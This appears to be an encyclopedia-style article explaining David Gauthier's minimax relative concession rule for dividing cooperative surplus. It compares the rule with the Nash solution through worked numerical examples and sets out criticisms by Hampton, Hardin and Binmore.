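# Minimax relative concession as a rule rational contractors would accept

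## The bargaining problem and Gauthier's contractarian project

Minimax relative concession is a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier (1932–2023) made it the centre of a theory of justice. A party's relative concession is the share of their possible gain that they give up to get an agreement. Under the rule, the parties choose the feasible outcome at which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) argued that rational bargaining would lead self-interested people to this rule, and that the rule is also a principle of fairness. His argument draws on bargaining theory, a branch of game theory that began with a short paper by the mathematician John Nash.

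### The bargaining problem

Two people face a bargaining problem when they can both gain by cooperating in more than one way but disagree about which way is best. Nash's examples in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) include trade between two nations and negotiation between an employer and a union. Neither side can force a deal on the other, and if they fail to agree, each gets only what it would have had without cooperating.

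Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, formally defines a bargaining problem as a pair (S, d). The feasible set S contains the payoff pairs (x₁, x₂), one payoff for each party, that possible agreements would produce. The baseline d = (d₁, d₂) is what the parties get if there is no agreement. Either party can bring about d alone by refusing to agree, but every other point in S needs the consent of both. At least one point in S must give both parties more than d, since otherwise they would have nothing to bargain about. The cooperative surplus is what they can gain together beyond the baseline.

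Theorists also assume that S is convex, which means that the straight line between any two feasible points lies inside S. This is plausible because the parties can use lotteries to choose between outcomes. A couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema can toss a coin, and for each of them the value of the coin toss lies halfway between the values of the two outings.

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no feasible alternative gives one party more without giving another party less. Rational bargainers should not settle on an outcome that is not Pareto optimal, because one of them could still gain without the other losing. Nor should either accept less than the baseline. These two conditions rule out many outcomes, but they usually leave a stretch of the boundary of S along which every gain for one party is a loss for the other. A solution to the bargaining problem is a method for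 picking one point from that stretch.

The payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent a person's preferences, including preferences among gambles. Gauthier counts only considered preferences, which a person holds after adequate experience and reflection. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so if u represents someone's preferences, then so does au + b, for any b and any positive a. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, compares the scale to temperature, where the zero and the size of a degree are matters of choice. Doubling Ann's numbers changes nothing about her preferences, so if Ann gains 6 and Ben gains 3, it does not follow that Ann gains more than Ben.

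Two negotiations with the same S and d count as the same problem, whatever the parties are negotiating about. Who needs the gains more, or who did the work, affects the solution only through the payoffs. Kıbrıs reports this as a standing criticism of the approach, and it applies to every solution that uses only S and d.

### The Nash solution

When Gauthier wrote, the standard answer was Nash's. The Nash solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the baseline:

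maximize (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂), over all x in S with x₁ ≥ d₁ and x₂ ≥ d₂.

Nash illustrates his solution with a barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, and each assigns a utility to every object. The product of their gains is largest when Bill hands over everything but the box and Jack everything but the hat. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Because the units of each person's utility are arbitrary, these figures don't show that Bill got the better deal. If Nash had measured Jack's utilities in units half the size, Jack's gain would be 10 and every possible product would double, so the same trade would still have the largest product.

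Nash derived the product rule by laying down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proving that only one solution meets them all. The usual modern list has four conditions. Pareto optimality excludes any outcome that the parties could improve on together. Symmetry requires that both parties receive the same payoff when the problem looks identical from both sides; Nash took it to express equal bargaining skill. Scale invariance requires that the solution not change when a party's utility is measured in other units or from another zero. (Nash built this into his account of utility and did not number it among his axioms.) Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that if x is the solution and the feasible set shrinks but still contains x, with the baseline unchanged, then x is still the solution.

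For any bargaining problem, the proof starts from the feasible point where the product of gains is largest. Scale invariance permits rescaling both utilities so that the baseline becomes (0, 0) and this point becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can now have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make the whole line from (1, 1) to that point feasible, and somewhere on that line the product would exceed 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1). The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set with the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 as its edge. For the larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1) as the solution. The original set lies inside the larger one and contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives (1, 1) is its solution too.

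Kıbrıs illustrates the Nash solution with an example in which the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate over a tariff t between 0 and 1. Each side gets 0 if they fail to agree. If a deal is worth 1 − t to the Union and t to the candidate, the Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2. Doubling the Union's payoffs leaves the tariff at 1/2, as scale invariance requires. But if the candidate becomes risk-averse, so that a deal is worth √t to it, the tariff falls to 1/3. In general, a party does better under the Nash solution when its opponent is more risk-averse. This is believable as a forecast of how hard bargaining ends, but much less attractive as a standard of fairness. Bargaining theorists use solutions for both purposes, to describe what negotiators will do and to advise arbitrators. Gauthier wanted one rule to serve as both an account of rational agreement and a principle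 of justice.

Most of the dispute over Nash's axioms concerns independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose two parties can divide gains of up to 10 in total, from a baseline of (0, 0). The Nash solution is (5, 5). If every outcome that gives the second party more than 5 is removed, (5, 5) remains the solution because it is still available, although the second party now receives the most it could get and the first receives only half of the most it could get. Whether the removed outcomes were irrelevant depends on whether a party's best prospects should influence what it can reasonably claim, and Gauthier thought they should. In *Bargaining and Justice* (1985), he treated the Nash solution as the view he had to answer, and argued against both this axiom and the economist Frederik Zeuthen's model of the bargaining process, which the Nash solution formalizes.

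### Morality as the outcome of a bargain

Gauthier's interest in bargaining came from an old problem about morality. In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, Gauthier (1979) imagines being offered a choice of pieces of cake and greedily taking the largest. Someone protests that this is unfair. Heeding the protest seems to mean acting against his own preference, and if acting rationally means acting on one's preferences, it is hard to see what reason he has to do so. Gauthier rejects two replies, that deep down he really prefers to be fair, and that reason obliges him to count other people's preferences along with his own. He argues that both start from moral assumptions, and so cannot show a sceptic that morality has a basis outside itself.

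Gauthier's own reply starts from situations in which everyone loses because everyone pursues their own interest. In a simple case from the 1983 lectures, adapted from the political scientist Russell Hardin, ten people can each pay $5 for one unit of a public good, and each unit is worth $1 to every one of them. If all pay, each receives $10 of benefit for $5. But if n of the others pay, a person who also pays ends up with n − 4 dollars, and a person who does not pay ends up with n. Not paying is better whatever n is, so nobody pays and nobody gains anything. This problem does not arise in a perfectly competitive market, where he holds that people would have no need of moral constraints. Elsewhere, they can do better by agreeing to limit the pursuit of their own advantage.

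The 1979 paper describes several factories that pollute one another's air. Together they would save money by switching to a cleaner method of disposal, but some suffer little from the smoke and others would find the change very expensive, so the agreement has to include compensation. Many schedules of payment would leave every factory better off, so it is not obvious which one they should accept. It is also not obvious why any factory should keep to the agreement, since each would do best if the others stopped polluting while it carried on.

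*Morals by Agreement* separates these two questions from a third, about where the parties start. A factory that may pollute until someone pays it to stop has a stronger bargaining position than one that may not pollute. Gauthier derives minimax relative concession as the answer to the first question while leaving the starting point open, and later settles the starting point with a proviso against gains made at others' expense.

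Gauthier's answer to the compliance problem is constrained maximization, a disposition to keep to fair and mutually beneficial arrangements with others who share it, even when cheating would benefit them more. He argues that constrained maximizers can expect to do better than straightforward maximizers, who always take the largest gain available, because they can join cooperative arrangements that exclude known cheats. The argument holds only if there are enough constrained maximizers and they are reasonably good at recognizing one another.

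Gauthier considers the set of all principles that people might follow in their dealings with one another, including the egoistic principle e, on which each person maximizes their own utility. Person i assigns to each principle p a value vᵢ(p). An acceptable principle r must be better than egoism for everyone, so that vᵢ(r) > vᵢ(e) for every i. Whether r is chosen then depends on how it compares with the alternatives. The choice of a moral principle therefore has exactly the structure of a bargaining problem, with principles in place of agreements and general egoism as the baseline.

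Gauthier's bargain is hypothetical and serves as a test for existing practices. He removes two features of real negotiations. The parties choose their principles before any social institutions exist, so they bring only their natural assets and none of the advantages that an existing society has given them. Ideally rational representatives then bargain for them, so nobody gains from being a tough or skilful negotiator.

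Gauthier eventually gave up the bargaining framework. In work from 2013, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, he treats the parties as rational cooperators who look for a Pareto-optimal outcome, rather than as maximizers striking a bargain. He then recommends maximin proportionate gain, a principle that maximizes the smallest share of a possible gain that anyone receives. This measure is close to the one he used in 1986, but he gives a different reason for accepting it.

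### Contractors who know who they are

The parties to Gauthier's bargain know their own talents, circumstances and interests. In this he differs from the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, the two most prominent theorists who had tied morality to rational choice before him. Rawls places his parties behind a "veil of ignorance", where none of them knows who in society they will turn out to be. Since nothing then distinguishes the parties, they have nothing to bargain over, and a single person choosing under uncertainty can stand in for them all. Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism also rests on the choice of an individual who does not know their own position. Gauthier objects that both turn a problem about how people deal with one another into a problem for one person facing fixed but unknown circumstances. He finds it extraordinary that neither saw bargaining theory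 as the natural link between morality and rational choice, though he grants that Rawls at least gave reasons for preferring individual decision. Rawls had demanded that a moral theory take the distinction between persons seriously. Gauthier thinks only a bargain does this, because it must be rational for each party given their actual talents, circumstances and interests.

Philosophers now distinguish contractarians from contractualists. Contractarians, following Thomas Hobbes, derive moral rules from an agreement among people who want to further their own interests. Gauthier, Jan Narveson and James Buchanan are the usual examples. Contractualists, following Immanuel Kant, start from a commitment to justify rules to each person as someone who deserves respect. They include Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. A contractualist can therefore build fairness into the set-up of the contract, while a contractarian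 has to derive it from bargaining that starts from premises with no moral content.

The harder route is attractive because its conclusions should hold even for people with no prior concern for morality. If rules are rational for the selfish, a society can expect them to survive the presence of selfish people. The drawback is that the agreement may leave out those who have nothing to offer the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes a further worry, that rules designed for resolutely self-interested parties may suit actual people badly. People who trust one another might find such rules clumsy and inefficient, and someone persuaded to be decent by self-interest may be decent for the wrong sort of reason. This worry is less serious for Gauthier's reply to the sceptic, who by assumption wants a self-interested reason, than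 for using his rule to guide people who already care about being fair.

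## How relative concession is measured and minimized

Gauthier's contractors bargain in two stages. Each first claims the most they could get from cooperation. No agreement can satisfy all these claims, so they then have to make concessions, and the rule determines how large the concessions should be.

### Claims and concessions

A party's claim is the most they could receive while everyone else still gets at least the baseline. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, lists a further limit from *Morals by Agreement*, that nobody can claim a share of the surplus that they did not help to create. Together, the parties' claims make up the ideal point, which Gauthier calls the claim point and which usually lies outside the feasible set. A concession point is an outcome that falls short of the claims but that one party thinks the others might accept. The blog post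 *Morals by Agreement (Part 2)* (2010) compares the process to market haggling, where the buyer opens too low, the seller opens too high, and both move until they meet.

Let mᵢ be party i's ideal payoff, dᵢ their baseline payoff and xᵢ what they get from a proposed agreement. Their absolute concession is mᵢ − xᵢ. Because this number depends on the units of the party's utility, Gauthier divides it by mᵢ − dᵢ, the concession they would make if they gave up everything they could gain:

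relative concession: cᵢ(x) = (mᵢ − xᵢ) / (mᵢ − dᵢ)

A party's relative concession is 0 if they get their full claim and 1 if they get only the baseline. The rule selects the feasible outcome x at which the largest of the parties' relative concessions, c₁(x), …, cₙ(x), is smallest.

The same range can also serve to measure what a party gains:

relative benefit: bᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − dᵢ) / (mᵢ − dᵢ)

The two numerators add up to mᵢ − dᵢ, so for every party and every outcome

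cᵢ(x) + bᵢ(x) = 1.

Whoever makes the largest relative concession therefore receives the smallest relative benefit, so minimizing the largest concession also maximizes the smallest benefit. Gauthier calls this second version of the rule maximin relative benefit. He uses the concession version to say what a rational bargainer would accept and the benefit version to say what is fair. In the 1979 paper, Gauthier explains that profiting at another's expense is unfair because one person's share is possible only if another accepts a smaller share than anyone needs to accept.

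Uzan-Milofsky notes that most of Gauthier's work up to 1979 relied on the benefit version, in reaction to Rawls, and that *Morals by Agreement* starts from concessions to ground the theory in rationality. The algebra guarantees that both versions select the same outcome, but separate arguments are needed to establish whether rational bargainers would choose it and whether it is fair.

Nash's approach lacks this symmetry. Nalebuff (2019) points out in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* that Nash's axioms give different results depending on whether the parties frame the negotiation in terms of gains over no agreement or sacrifices from an ideal.

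### A worked example

Suppose that Ann and Ben get nothing unless they agree, so the baseline is (0, 0), with Ann's payoff written first. The frontier of the feasible set consists of two straight segments, one from (0, 50) to (50, 40) and the other from (50, 40) to (100, 0). Ann's best outcome is (100, 0), which leaves Ben at his baseline, so she claims 100. Ben's best outcome is (0, 50), so he claims 50. The ideal point is (100, 50), which is far outside the feasible set.

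At every point on the straight line from the baseline to the ideal point, Ann and Ben make the same relative concession. Ben's payoff on this line is half of Ann's, so x₂ = 0.5x₁. The line crosses the steeper part of the frontier, where x₂ = 80 − 0.8x₁. Setting the two expressions equal gives 1.3x₁ = 80, so Ann gets 61.54 and Ben gets 30.77. Ann gives up 38.46 of a possible 100 and Ben gives up 19.23 of a possible 50, which is 38.5% for each of them.

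No other feasible outcome makes the largest concession smaller. At (70, 24), Ann would concede 30% and Ben 52%. At (55, 36), Ann would concede 45% and Ben 28%.

Other standards select other outcomes from the same problem:

| Standard | Outcome (Ann, Ben) | Ann's relative concession | Ben's relative concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax relative concession | (61.5, 30.8) | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Nash solution | (50, 40) | 50% | 20% |
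| Equal gains | (41.7, 41.7) | 58.3% | 16.7% |
| Equal absolute concessions | (72.2, 22.2) | 27.8% | 55.6% |
| Splitting the difference | (50, 25) | 50% | 50% |
| Largest sum | (100, 0) | 0% | 100% |

The Nash solution is the corner of the frontier, where the product of the gains is 2,000, compared with about 1,893 at the outcome the rule selects. With equal absolute concessions, Ann and Ben each give up 27.8 units, which is more than half of Ben's possible gain but little more than a quarter of Ann's.

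Ann and Ben could split the difference by tossing a coin between her favourite outcome and his, which puts them halfway between the two, at (50, 25). Their relative concessions are then equal, but the outcome is wasteful, because (50, 40) would give Ben 15 more without giving Ann less. Minimax relative concession instead selects the point where the line from the baseline through (50, 25) meets the frontier.

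### Why the units do not matter

Now suppose we halve the unit of Ben's utility, which doubles all his numbers. The frontier runs through (0, 100), (50, 80) and (100, 0), and the ideal point is (100, 100). The rule selects (61.5, 61.5), which is the same agreement as before in the new units. The Nash solution is also the same agreement as before, now written as (50, 80).

Each of the remaining standards on the frontier now selects a different agreement than before, although neither the options nor anyone's preferences have changed. Equal gains and equal absolute concessions both move to (61.5, 61.5), the agreement that minimax relative concession selects. The largest sum moves from the agreement that gives Ben nothing to the Nash solution.

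The rule is unaffected because a change of scale cancels out of the ratio. When au + b replaces u, b disappears from every difference between two payoffs, and a multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike:

(a·mᵢ − a·xᵢ) / (a·mᵢ − a·dᵢ) = (mᵢ − xᵢ) / (mᵢ − dᵢ)

The same holds for relative benefit, so both ratios are scale invariant. *Morals by Agreement (Part 2)* contrasts them with two other ways of comparing bargainers. Harsanyi assumes that their utilities come in the same units, and the economist Ken Binmore uses an index that fixes how many units of one person's utility are worth one unit of another's. Gauthier needs neither, but his ratio is also less informative. Although Ann and Ben each give up 38.5% of what they could have gained, the loss may matter more to one of them than to the other.

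### Equal concessions and the smallest maximum

The rule equalizes relative concessions in the example, but according to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier warns against mistaking equality for the rule itself. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, quotes Gauthier's summary of the rule, on which each bargainer offers a concession "no greater in relative magnitude than the minimax concession". The minimax concession is therefore a maximum, and some parties may concede less.

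If there is a Pareto-optimal outcome at which everyone makes the same relative concession, the rule selects it. Any other outcome whose largest concession is no greater than that shared concession must give every party at least as much. Since the first outcome is Pareto optimal, the other outcome must then give everyone exactly the same payoffs.

Such an outcome may not exist if the parties cannot use lotteries. Suppose Ann and Ben can choose only between (50, 40) and (80, 16), again with a baseline of (0, 0). Their claims are now 80 and 40. At (50, 40), Ann concedes 37.5% and Ben concedes nothing. At (80, 16), Ann concedes nothing and Ben concedes 60%. The concessions are unequal either way, and the rule selects (50, 40) because its largest concession is smaller. With three or more parties, the rule can select unequal concessions even when lotteries are available.

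### Dividing a fixed sum

The rule divides a fixed surplus equally when the surplus is divisible, like money, each party's utility is linear in the amount they receive, and each could claim the whole surplus. If the surplus is K and party i receives sᵢ of it, their relative benefit is sᵢ/K. Equal relative benefits then mean equal amounts, so each of n parties receives K/n.

This splits the surplus equally, not the total return. If Ann puts $600 into a venture and Ben puts in $200, and each would otherwise have kept their stake, a return of $1,000 leaves a surplus of $200. Ann ends up with $700 and Ben with $300. Each makes a profit of $100, although Ann put in three times as much as Ben.

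Uzan-Milofsky reports that Gauthier accepts this result, in which people contribute according to their means and benefit equally, only where each person's contribution is indispensable. If someone else could have taken Ben's place, Ben could not claim the whole surplus, and the argument for an equal split would fail. Uzan-Milofsky objects that Gauthier seems to assume all the bargainers need one another equally, which is hard to reconcile with real cases.

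The split also depends on the assumption of linear utility. In the tariff negotiation between the European Union and a risk-averse candidate country, each side could get at most 1, so the rule equalizes their payoffs. Solving 1 − t = √t gives a tariff of about 0.38. This is better for the candidate than the 1/3 tariff under the Nash solution but worse than the 1/2 it would get if it were not risk-averse, so Gauthier's rule is open to the same complaint as Nash's.

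### Gauthier's own examples

The blog post *Morals by Agreement (Part 3)* (2010) describes two examples from chapter five of Gauthier's book. In one, Anne has invited Jane and Brian to a party. Jane wants to go, but not if Brian will be there, and Brian wants to go only if Jane does. If they do not coordinate, no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, but there is an equilibrium in which Jane goes with probability 1/4 and Brian with probability 1/2. Jane's expected utility is then 1/2 and Brian's is 3/8, and Gauthier uses these values as the baseline.

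In this example, the frontier is the straight line on which the two utilities add up to 1. Jane can claim 5/8, since anything more would leave Brian with less than 3/8, and Brian can claim 1/2. Each therefore stands to gain at most 1/8. The rule selects (9/16, 7/16), where each gains 1/16 and makes a relative concession of 1/2. Jane goes to the party, and Brian uses a random device to decide, going with probability 7/16 and staying home with probability 9/16. Because the frontier is straight, splitting the difference between the two claims would give the same result.

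In the other example, Adelaide and Ernest can work together on a project that neither can carry out alone. Adelaide would make $500 if she received all the gains after covering Ernest's costs, and Ernest would make only $50 if he received them after covering hers. The baseline is (0, 0) and the frontier is a curve. The rule gives Adelaide about $353 and Ernest about $35, so each makes a relative concession of roughly 0.3.

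Ernest can complain that Adelaide gains ten times as much as he does. Adelaide can reply that she has given up $147 from her claim, while he has given up only $15. Gauthier argues that anyone drawn to a principle of equal gain should also consider a principle of equal loss, which favours Adelaide. He adds that people can compare gains and losses like this only in the few cases where utility corresponds directly to money.

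Equal gains and equal losses lead to very different divisions in this case. Gauthier's figures fit a frontier shaped like a quarter of an ellipse, on which equal gains would give each person just under $50. Adelaide would then give up about $450 and Ernest about 25 cents. Equal losses would cost each of them about $32, leaving Adelaide with $468 and Ernest with $18. The rule gives Ernest an amount between these two, as many other divisions would, so the comparison makes the rule look like a reasonable compromise but does not single out equal proportions.

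Uzan-Milofsky calls the rule's solution "rather egalitarian" and compares it with the Nash solution in a case that the philosopher Brian Barry discusses in *Theories of Justice*. The Nash solution would allow a man named Matthew to play 93% of the time, while Gauthier's rule would allow him 56%. The case of Adelaide and Ernest shows that the rule can also produce very unequal results, at least in dollars, because it is meant to equalize only relative benefit.

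Gauthier defends such results by connecting them to what people contribute. He wants the ratio of benefit to contribution to be as equal as possible for everyone. When the parties are not dividing a fixed amount of a transferable good, he holds that shares meet this standard if they are proportional to claims. Adelaide's claim is ten times Ernest's, so her share should be ten times his. Fried (2003), in *Proportionate Taxation as a Fair Division of the Social Surplus*, treats Gauthier's account as a recent variant of an argument, going back to Adam Smith, that proportionate taxation is fair because it fairly divides the surplus from social cooperation.

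A claim probably does not measure a contribution. Adelaide and Ernest can earn nothing without each other, so in that respect they contribute equally. Adelaide's claim is larger because the project could pay her more, and nothing in the example shows that she works harder or puts more in. If the project could pay her up to $1,000, with Ernest's prospects unchanged and the frontier stretched to match, her claim and her share would both double without any change in what she does, and Ernest would still get $35.

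## The argument that rational bargainers would accept the rule

Gauthier argues for minimax relative concession from four premises about what rational bargainers claim and concede. He thinks the premises hold for anyone who wants to maximize their own utility and knows that the others want to do the same. His bargainers know one another's options and preferences, so nobody can bluff. Threats don't help either, because he thinks nobody would believe a fully rational person who threatened to act against their own interests.

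### The four premises

1. Maximal claims: each party claims the most they could get from cooperation, but only from cooperation in which they take part.
2. Possible agreement: given these claims, each party supposes that there is some feasible outcome that every rational party would be willing to accept.
3. Matching concessions: each party is willing to make a relative concession as large as the largest one they think another rational party would be willing to make.
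4. No excess: nobody is willing to concede more than possible agreement and matching concessions require.

Gauthier thinks agreement is possible because everyone gains by cooperating and knows that everyone else does too. He argues that the parties would make matching concessions because they are equally rational. Each tries to keep their own concessions small, so none can expect another rational person to make a concession that they would refuse to make themselves. The ban on excess concessions applies utility maximization to bargaining, and Uzan-Milofsky regards it as common sense.

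### From the premises to the rule

In Ann and Ben's problem, for example, the maximal claims are 100 and 50, and these determine each person's relative concession at every outcome. The smallest possible maximum relative concession is 38.5%, so at every feasible outcome at least one of them concedes 38.5% or more.

Under the assumption of possible agreement, there is a feasible outcome that both bargainers would accept. At least one of them must therefore be willing to concede 38.5%. The other knows this and, under the assumption of matching concessions, must be willing to concede as much. They can then agree on (61.5, 30.8), where each concedes exactly 38.5%. Since neither needs to concede more to reach agreement, the ban on excess means that neither will. Every other Pareto-optimal outcome would require a larger concession from one of them, so (61.5, 30.8) is the only agreement left.

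In his 1979 paper, Gauthier reached the same conclusion with a shorter argument. If it were not rational for one person to make the minimax concession, it would not be rational for anyone, because a policy that is rational for one person is rational for everyone. Rational agreement would then be impossible. But it is rational to enter into an agreement, so it must be rational to make the minimax concession. It can't be rational to make a larger one, because agreement doesn't require it.

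This version depends heavily on what counts as the same policy. Ann and Ben could both follow the policy of accepting the outcome with the largest product of gains, which is (50, 40). Ann would then concede 50% and Ben 20%. Ben would refuse to concede 38.5% and Ann would concede more than that, but they would still reach an agreement by following one policy. The 1979 argument excludes this only if a common policy must require the same relative concession from everyone, which is the principle of matching concessions.

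For two parties who can use lotteries, the conclusion does follow from the four premises. A critic therefore has to reject one of them.

### What each party can claim

Self-interested bargainers have an obvious reason to open with large claims. Gauthier argues that they should still claim only what they help to produce, because anyone who claims more will drive the others away or be excluded. Uzan-Milofsky replies that self-interested bargainers would claim as much as their bargaining power allowed, whatever they had contributed.

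Claims also depend on which deals the parties can make. In Gauthier's example of Adelaide and Ernest, the rule gives Adelaide about $353 and Ernest about $35, a total of $388. But they could make $500 if Adelaide took all the gains. She could then pay Ernest $100 and keep $400, which would leave both better off. Hardin (1988), in *Bargaining for Justice*, considers the reply that they are sharing goods, not money. He answers that they presumably also have money and could use it to compensate each other for a better allocation of the goods.

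If such payments are possible, Adelaide and Ernest can each claim the whole $500, and the rule gives them $250 each. That is about seven times what Ernest would get from the same project without the payments. Gauthier's ten-to-one division therefore depends on an unexplained limit on what the two can trade, though this doesn't refute the premise about claims.

Uzan-Milofsky reports three further objections from Hardin, all about applying the rule to a whole society. In a large economy, it is hard to tell how much any one person contributed to the surplus. Few people contribute so much that others would suffer if they withdrew, so hardly anyone can back a claim with a credible threat to leave. The rule also takes no account of the cost of organizing cooperation.

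Hampton (1988), in *Can We Agree on Morals?*, tests the rule on two investors. Abel has $400 and Mabel has $600. On their own they would earn 5%, which is $20 for Abel and $30 for Mabel. Together they can earn 10% from a fund that requires at least $700, so they make $100, of which $50 is surplus. The rule divides the surplus equally, giving Abel $45 and Mabel $55. Mabel can object that she put in 60% of the money and should get $60.

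The philosopher David Copp suggested defending the equal split on the grounds that Mabel's extra $200 earns $20 in the fund but would earn only $10 without Abel, so it seems fair for them to share the additional $10. Hampton replies that the higher return on the extra $200 depended on Mabel's first $400 as much as on Abel's $400. She asks why only Abel's $400 should entitle its owner to part of the profit on the extra $200.

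Hampton thinks arguments for different divisions can have the same "ring of fairness". According to Uzan-Milofsky, she concludes that Gauthier's talk of a contract conceals an appeal to intuitions about fairness. Gauthier replies that the case for the rule rests on an analysis of rational bargaining, whether or not the results appeal to our intuitions. This is a reasonable reply to the disagreement between Abel and Mabel, since conflicting intuitions don't show what rational investors would accept.

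Hampton also objects on grounds of self-interest. Suppose Mabel meets Gable, who has $400 and wants to join a similar fund. She can invest $300 with Abel and $300 with Gable. Each partnership earns $70, of which $35 is surplus, and under the rule Mabel receives $32.50 from each. Her total is $65, compared with $55 if she invests everything with Abel. Because the rule favours whoever contributes less, large investors have a reason to split their money among several partnerships. They can also use this option to insist on a proportional division from the start.

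What Mabel can rationally demand from Abel therefore depends on what she could get from other partners, as well as on what she could earn alone. Gauthier had restricted the problem to people who can join only one society, but Hampton points out that even a single society offers many possible partners. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier granted that it can be hard to determine who should cooperate with whom, but saw no reason to doubt that applying the rule in stages would give a satisfactory answer.

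### Why wanting an agreement does not settle its terms

Ann and Ben both prefer every outcome above the baseline to no agreement, but they may not settle on the same one. Ann might hold out for 70 because she expects Ben to give in, while Ben holds out for 40 because he expects Ann to give in. Both would then end up with nothing. Gauthier treats deadlock as irrational, but Uzan-Milofsky objects that Gauthier's case for agreement depends on assuming that the parties want to cooperate above all else.

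In *Social Contract II*, Binmore (1988) raises the deeper objection that rational self-interest does not determine the terms of an agreement until someone specifies how the parties bargain. Gauthier had asked whether any principles of rational bargaining apply as universally as the principle of maximizing expected utility. Binmore thinks none do, and a game devised by Nash shows why.

In Nash's demand game, Ann and Ben each name a payoff at the same time. If their demands are jointly feasible, each gets what they demanded. If not, both get nothing. A pair of demands is a Nash equilibrium if neither party could do better by changing their own demand while the other's stays the same. (This is a different idea from the Nash solution, which selects an outcome without considering the parties' strategies.)

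If Ann expects Ben to demand 30.8, her best demand is 61.5. A smaller demand would give her less, and a larger one would leave her with nothing. Ben's best response to a demand of 61.5 is 30.8, so the outcome that Gauthier's rule selects is an equilibrium. But so is every other Pareto-optimal outcome that gives both parties something, such as (50, 40) or (90, 8), and Ann and Ben cannot tell from the game alone which one to expect.

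Nash obtained a definite answer by making the parties slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Let p(x, y) be the probability that demands x and y are compatible. If Ben demands b, Ann chooses x to maximize her expected payoff, x·p(x, b). If Ann demands a, Ben chooses y to maximize y·p(a, y). At an equilibrium (a, b), both of these conditions hold:

a·p₁ = −p and b·p₂ = −p

Here p is the probability of a deal at (a, b), and p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which it changes as Ann's and Ben's demands rise. The conditions mean that a 1% increase in either party's demand must lower the probability of a deal by 1% of its value. Otherwise that party would do better with a different demand.

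The outcome (61.5, 30.8) fails this test. A 1% increase in Ann's demand is about 0.62 units, and at that part of the frontier each extra unit for Ann leaves 0.8 fewer for Ben. Her increase therefore leaves about 0.49 fewer units for Ben, while a 1% increase in his own demand is only 0.31 units. Ann's increase endangers the deal more than Ben's does, so the two conditions cannot both hold there. They can both hold only near (50, 40), the Nash solution, and every equilibrium approaches that outcome as the uncertainty shrinks.

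Other procedures lead to other outcomes, even with the same options and baseline. If Ann can make one final offer, which Ben must accept or reject, she can keep almost everything, because Ben gains by accepting any positive amount. If they take turns making offers in quick succession and are equally impatient, they end up at (50, 40), as the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed. The economist Hervé Moulin designed a procedure that leads to (61.5, 30.8), although Binmore finds its rules artificial.

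Binmore's case against possible agreement is therefore a little different from Uzan-Milofsky's. The parties may well be right to suppose that some outcome is acceptable to all of them. But many outcomes are, and Gauthier doesn't specify the procedure that determines which one rational parties reach. To single out (61.5, 30.8), he has to rely on matching concessions.

### Two meanings of "concession"

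Binmore's main criticism concerns Gauthier's argument from equal rationality. Gauthier first says that a utility maximizer tries to minimize their own concession. This is true by definition, because a party's relative concession falls whenever their payoff rises. He then concludes that no one can expect another rational person to make a concession unless they would make a "similar concession" themselves. "Concession" needs a richer meaning here, because Gauthier is now using it to compare what two people do.

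Binmore is willing to accept that a rational person would not expect someone else to do what they would not do themselves in identical circumstances. Gauthier extends this to equivalent circumstances, so he needs to say when two people's circumstances are equivalent. He seems to treat them as equivalent whenever the parties choose from the same range of relative concessions, from 0 to 1, whatever else differs.

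If Ben concedes 20% of his claim, Ann can have 50, which is half of hers. If Ann concedes 20% of her claim, Ben can have 16, which is 32% of his. Ben's concession therefore helps Ann more than hers helps him. Someone might think this is a reason for Ann to concede more, or that only the size of the sacrifice matters. The assumption that Ann and Ben are equally rational doesn't favour either view.

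### Zeuthen's principle and the choice of a measure

Binmore also complains that Gauthier gives no reason for using his measure of concession in this argument. Gauthier emphasizes that the measure is scale invariant, but other measures are too. One comes from Zeuthen, who proposed in 1930 that the party less willing to risk a breakdown should make the next concession. Harsanyi later revived the idea as a general principle of bargaining.

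Suppose that Ann proposes (61.5, 30.8) and Ben proposes (50, 40). If Ann accepts Ben's proposal, she gets 50 for certain. If she insists on her own, she may get 61.5, but she may also get nothing. The largest probability of breakdown that she would be willing to risk is

(61.5 − 50) / 61.5 ≈ 0.19.

For Ben, the corresponding figure is

(40 − 30.8) / 40 ≈ 0.23.

Ann is less willing to risk a breakdown, so Zeuthen's principle says that she should give way.

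The principle leads to the Nash solution because the party who concedes is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product of gains. Ann's ratio is 1 − 50/61.5 and Ben's is 1 − 30.8/40. Ann's is smaller because 50 × 40 is greater than 61.5 × 30.8. She must therefore accept Ben's proposal or make a new one with a larger product. In general, the parties keep conceding until one of them proposes the outcome with the largest product.

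On Gauthier's measure, Ann would have to give up 50% of her claim to accept Ben's proposal, whereas Ben would have to give up only 38.5% of his to accept hers. If the party facing the smaller relative concession should give way, Ben should concede. Zeuthen's principle requires Ann to concede here, although Uzan-Milofsky presents Gauthier's rule as an application of that principle.

The two measures agree at the start, when each party asks for their full claim. They diverge later because Zeuthen measures each concession from a party's latest proposal, while Gauthier always measures it from the opening claim. Gauthier's figure of 50% is the risk of breakdown that Ann would accept for a chance of getting 100. By the time she proposes (61.5, 30.8), she is no longer trying to get 100, so it is hard to see why that risk should affect what she does next.

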